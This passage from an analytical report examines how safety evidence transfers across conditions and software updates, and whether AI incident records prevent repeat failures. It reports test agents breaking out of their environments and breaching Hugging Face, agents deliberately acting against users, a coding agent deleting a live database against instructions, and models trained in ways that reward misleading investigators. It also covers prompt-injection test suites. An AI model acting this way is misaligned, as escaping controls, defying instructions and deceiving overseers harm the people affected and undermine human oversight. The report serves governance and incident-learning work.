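*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses an invented example to show how much old evidence counts in a new setting. A self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of its driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the paper assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse. If the car has 200 clean situations in summer, adding 1,000 clean ones from winter raises the guaranteed confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. The 1,000 winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds little.

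Going from 14% and 9% to 90% confidence takes judgement rather than calculation. A count of difficult situations includes only the kinds somebody thought to list. Summer may bring more cyclists and a lower evening sun on some streets, and the car may handle those worse than rain.

A safety record is easier to apply in another setting if the company keeps it separately for each condition. Suppose a car has 0.5 crashes per million miles on dry roads and 5 on wet ones. In a city where 10% of the driving is on wet roads, its overall rate is 0.95. In a city where 50% is, it would be 2.75, almost three times as high. Someone who has only the first city's overall rate can't calculate the second. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a similar method, which estimates failure probabilities for particular situations instead of relying on total mileage.

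Splitting the record by condition also shows how little data there is for some conditions. If only 1% of 300 million miles without a death were in snow, the snow record is 3 million miles. By the rule of three, that supports a claim of no more than one death per million miles, a limit 100 times higher than the one the full record supports. A record provides no evidence about conditions that never occurred in it, as with Ariane 5's trajectory.

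The type of failure also matters. A monitor that determines when a car should brake can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but a coarse log may record only that the monitor failed four times. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They describe a log that avoids this by recording the software version, the driving conditions and the correct decision each time.

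### Starting small

A company that cannot show beforehand that its system is safe enough can limit its risk while it learns. Suppose every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start. After n miles without a failure, the chance of another n miles without one is about 50%, but the chance of another n/10 miles without one is about 91%. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this into a method for introducing a new type of system. The company starts on a small scale, keeps the risk of an accident in each stage acceptable, and uses each safe stage to justify a larger one.

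Deploying a system in stages suits robotaxis, since a company can begin with ten cars. It suits a grid controller less well, because a year at one quiet substation may include no emergency. It also relies on the system staying the same between stages.

### Systems that learn or change often

Companies update self-driving software every few weeks or months, and each update raises the "no worse" question again. Many point to a long trend of improvement, such as safety drivers having to take over less often. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for not basing safety claims on such trends. First, drivers who come to trust a car may intervene less even when they should, so the number of takeovers can fall without the car becoming safer. Second, passengers depend on the latest update, which may have made the car less safe, and a forecast based on earlier updates will not change until the next failure.

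*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is more pessimistic. It says that using data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain how the models work. This seems right for the component alone. A whole vehicle's earlier record may still be partly usable if a simple safety system limits what the learned component can do and engineers leave that system unchanged. The record transfers only partly because an updated model makes different mistakes, which the safety system may be worse at catching.

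Comparing the two versions directly would give better evidence. Engineers can run both through the same simulated and recorded situations, including every past incident, and look for any that the old version handled and the new one does not. If they find none in 3,000 situations, the rule of three puts the rate of such new failures below about one in 1,000 for situations like those in the collection. Waymo's August 2025 update would have passed this test if the collection had no stopped school buses. Zhao and colleagues also mention restricting how the model trains so that an update cannot break certain safety constraints, but they say a sound argument that every update is an improvement is "yet to be invented".

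A company could also test its own judgement by counting how many of the updates it approved as no worse later proved harmful. After 20 good updates in a row, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an approved update is harmful is about 14%. To justify the 99% confidence in the City B example, the company would need to lower that bound to 1%, which would take about 300 good updates in a row, or about 470 updates if one of them was harmful.

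## Whether recorded lessons prevent repeats

A company can study an old failure, write a requirement from it and still have the same failure again. To prove that a recorded lesson prevented a repeat, somebody would have to establish four things:

1. The failure followed a pattern that was already on record.
2. Someone who could prevent a repeat knew about the pattern, or could easily have found out.
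3. They changed something because of it.
4. Fewer repeats followed than would have happened without the change.

It is hard to show that a change prevented repeats, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The best substitute is to compare similar companies that did and did not make the change, with the same amount of use. Even that is difficult when failures are few. Suppose a certain failure happens ten times a year on average, and the next year it happens five times. If nothing had changed, the chance of five or fewer would still be about 7%. For a failure that happens 20 times a year on average, the chance of ten or fewer would be only about 1%. A year or so of records can therefore be enough to show that a remedy halved a common failure, but showing the same for a rare disaster may take decades. Companies also tend to act after an unusually bad year, so the count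 would probably have fallen the next year anyway.

The response to the 1974 crash near Dulles comes close to proving that recorded lessons can prevent repeats. Airline crews had repeatedly flown working aircraft into the ground. The US regulator responded by requiring large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when the ground is too close, and crashes of this kind became much rarer among US airlines. Radar and approach procedures also improved, so the device was not the only cause. But the lesson reached every airline because the regulator made them install the equipment.

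The main studies of AI incident records cover only the steps before the fourth condition, such as whether companies respond to a failure and whether developers worry about the failures that actually happen.

### How companies respond

In 2023, the AIID's editors began tagging reports in which a developer or operator publicly acknowledged an incident. They hoped companies would explain what had gone wrong and what they would change. Richards and colleagues examined a March 2025 copy of the database, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Only 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, had the tag, and only five of those reports were official responses volunteered by a company. None of the five had enough technical detail for another company to learn from.

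The other tagged reports were mostly comments companies gave when journalists or regulators asked, or reactions from people who were not responsible, such as victims and politicians. The companies often blamed a supplier or a user. When a hospital found that a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could adjust it to their own practice.

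Organisations seem to respond more substantially to AI failures when they face outside pressure. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, no regulation applied, and the company wrote a blog post promising to improve the technology. When Microsoft harmed an organisation instead of individual users, it opened an official inquiry within a month. Detroit's police announced tighter rules on face recognition only after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. These few cases come from a collection that depends on press reports, so they suggest a pattern but don't prove it.

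Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same company had built and operated the system in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the operator was known made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a response. Most of these incidents were deepfakes, and the responses came from people other than the developer or operator, such as parents who demanded a new law. The comparison is therefore better evidence of public anger than of learning by companies.

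A company may also fix a fault without saying so, especially if it fears a lawsuit, so silence is weak evidence that it learned nothing. Repeated incidents are more informative. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes in the database, including several in which the car hit an emergency vehicle. One of the press reports they quote described such a crash as the third of its kind. The repeats show that the failure continued after it was on public record, but not that the crash rate stayed the same, because Tesla's cars were also driving more miles each year.

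### What developers worry about

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on AI models trained by others. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86, and sorted 874 incidents from the AIID by the concerns raised in the interviews. One incident could fall under several concerns.

| Concern | Average importance in the survey (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
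|---|---|---|
| Content of the data used to adapt the model | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Content of the model's original training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Storage and handling of data | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Reliability | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful or biased output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

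The three lowest-rated concerns are also the most common in the incidents. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to unintended use, such as a company letting software choose which employees to dismiss without anyone checking its choices. The Tempe crash and the Patriot shootdowns also involved people who relied too much on a machine.

The mismatch is smaller than it looks from the ranking. Every concern scored above 4, and 81% of respondents rated unintended use as very or extremely important. The incidents probably understate problems with data, because bad training data may cause an unreliable result, but journalists see only the result. Developers could also reasonably rate a rare failure as more important than a common one if they expect it to do more harm.

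Developers' habits may matter more than their ratings. Of the 16 developers interviewed, 14 described testing for failures, but only five described studying the model's documentation and known weaknesses beforehand, and only three described working out who would use the software and what could harm them. Records of past incidents would be most useful at that early stage, when the plan is still easy to change. However, fewer than one in ten survey respondents worked on safety-critical systems. Engineers at a railway or a power company usually have to follow stricter procedures, so the finding may not apply to them.

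Reading about incidents can change how people think. According to Richards and colleagues' summary of a classroom study by Feffer and colleagues, undergraduates on a machine-learning course understood AI harms better and felt more urgency about them after using the AIID. In the Farsight experiment, people listed more harms after using a tool that showed them incidents along with other material. Neither study followed participants into their jobs to see whether their products failed less often.

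### Who has to act

The AIID can't require a company to read an incident report, reply to it or change a product. The NTSB can't order changes either, but it addresses each recommendation to a named organisation, judges the reply and publishes the result, so anyone can find out if a company ignores a recommendation.

After the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a crossing lorry, the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers' attention better. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that Tesla's failure to restrict where drivers could use the system contributed to the crash. By early 2020, the other five carmakers had replied to the NTSB's request, but Tesla had not. Tesla knew about the recorded pattern, but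 nobody could make it accept the recommendation.

The road safety regulator, NHTSA, has that power because it can order a recall. In December 2023, after an investigation that began with crashes into emergency vehicles, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing. Waymo's school bus recall led to a similar inquiry. A regulator with legal power can therefore force a company to act, and can find out later if the remedy was poor, but the first remedy may still fail.

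Government agencies that buy AI often do not record what they learn. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Defense Department. None of the four systematically collected lessons from such purchases, because their policies did not require it. A government-wide memo had directed agencies to share what they learned through a common repository, but officials said they were not prepared to do so.

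One of the purchases was an AI system that assesses disaster damage from images for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Staff noticed that it had difficulty telling different types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA then extended its use of the vendor for another year. Engineers need this kind of warning when they move a system to a new place. Without a record, staff who use this one after a hurricane elsewhere in the country may not know that it could misjudge the damage there, even though others in their agency knew.

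The Defense Department's Maven programme did better. Its officials learned that their early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to account, and added more specific requirements to later contracts. But the lesson stayed largely within the programme, and officials at all the agencies told GAO that they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI.

GAO chose the purchases to cover a range of cases, so they do not represent all federal AI. Many of the lessons concern prices and data rights, not safety. GAO plausibly argues that agencies without shared lessons are more likely to repeat mistakes, but it did not measure repeats. All four agencies agreed to change their policies, but GAO still listed its four recommendations as open in July 2026.

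| Organisation | Can it order a change? | Does it check what happened afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | No | No, though it may record a repeat |
| GAO | No | Yes, it lists each recommendation as open or closed |
| NTSB | No | Yes, it judges and publishes each reply |
| NHTSA | Yes, through a recall | Yes, it can investigate whether a recall worked |

### AI agents and the Hugging Face breach

AI agents are new, and companies and governments are still working out how to learn from the agents' failures. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

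There were warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In May, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had escaped from test environments. OpenAI was one of four companies that gave METR access to models and internal information for the report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, writes that related behaviour also came to light at OpenAI in May and continued before the breach. OpenAI later conceded that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

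The pattern was therefore known, and OpenAI could have known about it. The breach is a clear case of a recorded warning that did not prevent a repeat, although two months is a short time to redesign a test environment. It also shows why near misses need a quick response.

OpenAI investigated the breach with the security firm CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote independent reports. OpenAI promised to isolate its test environments better, restrict their internet access, and use more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning. Publicity about the breach also seems to have prompted other companies to look for similar failures. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers quickly identified incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Finding them was useful, but it resulted from one highly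 publicized case rather than a routine way of sharing warnings.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the investigations that followed such incidents as limited and voluntary. They produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a compulsory report. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons among developers.

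GovAI makes seven recommendations. Governments should:

- require reports of near misses;
- cover incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use;
- require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses;
- make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it;
- specify which data developers must keep;
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
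- make developers plan how to fix a failure, check that they do it, and see that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The final recommendation matters most for preventing repeats, because the others mainly improve knowledge of what happened. The nuclear power industry's inspectors already check whether plants have acted on failures elsewhere, and the House's proposed programme for military AI includes a similar check. Legal protection for early reports would reduce the liability problem that McGregor describes, though perhaps not enough to satisfy companies that already face lawsuits.

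### What investigators should look for

METR wants outside researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. These researchers would be able to run the models and analyse the training data, and would establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived anyone, and whether the behaviour came from a particular part of its training.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that an investigation focused on a model's behaviour can end up giving the company its defence. They want investigators to examine what managers decided and how they set up the test. Singh argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026) that talk of agents "going rogue" hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. An agent has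 considerable freedom in how it does a task, but the company decides how much.

An investigation can cover both the software and the company's decisions, as the NTSB's did after the Uber crash in Tempe. If it had explained only the software, Uber could have fixed the software and still relied on one distracted person. A model's written reasoning can mislead investigators, which is a good reason to give outside researchers more access and to start with the decisions of managers, who leave emails and can answer questions.

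A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the breach. Some of them can force a company to hand over documents, which METR and Redwood could not do. But they are also looking for legal violations, so OpenAI's lawyers have reason to disclose as little as possible. Wei and Heim advise separating learning from punishment, but no official body has the sole job of learning from this case.

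### A registry of agent failures

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) present a collection of incidents that covers only AI agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to leave 487 records. Each record includes how the failure began, who or what acted, and whether anyone was harmed. In July 2025, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after people had repeatedly told it not to change anything. They classify this as harm, but classify EchoLeak, the weakness in Microsoft's Copilot, as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

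The registry's most promising use is to check whether tests cover the failures that have happened. It records 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test involves an attacker's hidden instruction, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database by itself. Developers can use this finding now by adding tests in which nobody attacks the agent but its permissions are too broad or its instructions conflict.

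The registry can't show which remedies work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not explain how the safeguards performed, and people rarely publish a case in which a safeguard held. About 38% of the records involve actual harm, but that share is a poor measure of the risk of using an agent, because it depends mostly on how many researchers published demonstrations and there is no count of how often people use agents. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, which is that their employer sells security products for agents. The registry's subtitle is *Toward Preventing Repeated AI Agent Failures*, and testing whether it helps do that would require following developers who use it and others who don't.

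### Whether aviation is a good model

Supporters of AI incident databases often point to aviation, with good reason. Airlines also competed with one another and pilots also feared punishment, but they learned to share their mistakes once they had a safe way to do it. Many of the lessons applied to any aircraft, just as the lesson of the San Francisco power cut applies beyond robotaxis. Aviation is one of the models for Carnegie Mellon University's proposed compulsory repository.

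Critics of the comparison can point out that aviation has other advantages besides recorded lessons. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, so a regulator can reach most of the fleet through a few manufacturers. By contrast, Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. A developer that publishes a model anyone can run on their own computer may never hear of the failures that follow. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that use a model.

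An aircraft design may also fly for decades, which leaves time to apply lessons from its failures, while an AI developer may replace a model before anyone has finished investigating its failures. Airline pilots need a licence and regular training, so a regulator can get a new lesson to all of them. Most chatbot users have had no training and would not see a safety bulletin.

Failures are also easier to investigate in aviation, because the NTSB can demand evidence and a flight recorder stores what the aircraft did. There is no accepted standard for what an analysis of an AI incident should contain. Matias and Zhang add that some training methods reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. An investigator may therefore have to treat the model's own account of a failure as unreliable.

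Even with these advantages, aviation regulators do not always act on a recorded failure in time to prevent a repeat. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the US regulator ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the failure. That December, it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the design. It had the legal power to ground the aircraft, but it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and relied on pilots to recover from the failure within seconds. The second crash happened in March 2019.

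The comparison with aviation fits some users of AI better than others. Railways, power grids and nuclear plants have trained staff, relatively few operators, and regulators who can inspect them, so they could adopt much of aviation's system by adding AI failures to the reports they already collect. For example, a grid regulator could require every utility to report when an AI controller's safeguard stops a wrong command, and then check whether other utilities with similar controllers have tested for the same error. Nobody has comparable authority over the thousands of businesses that connect an AI agent to their email.
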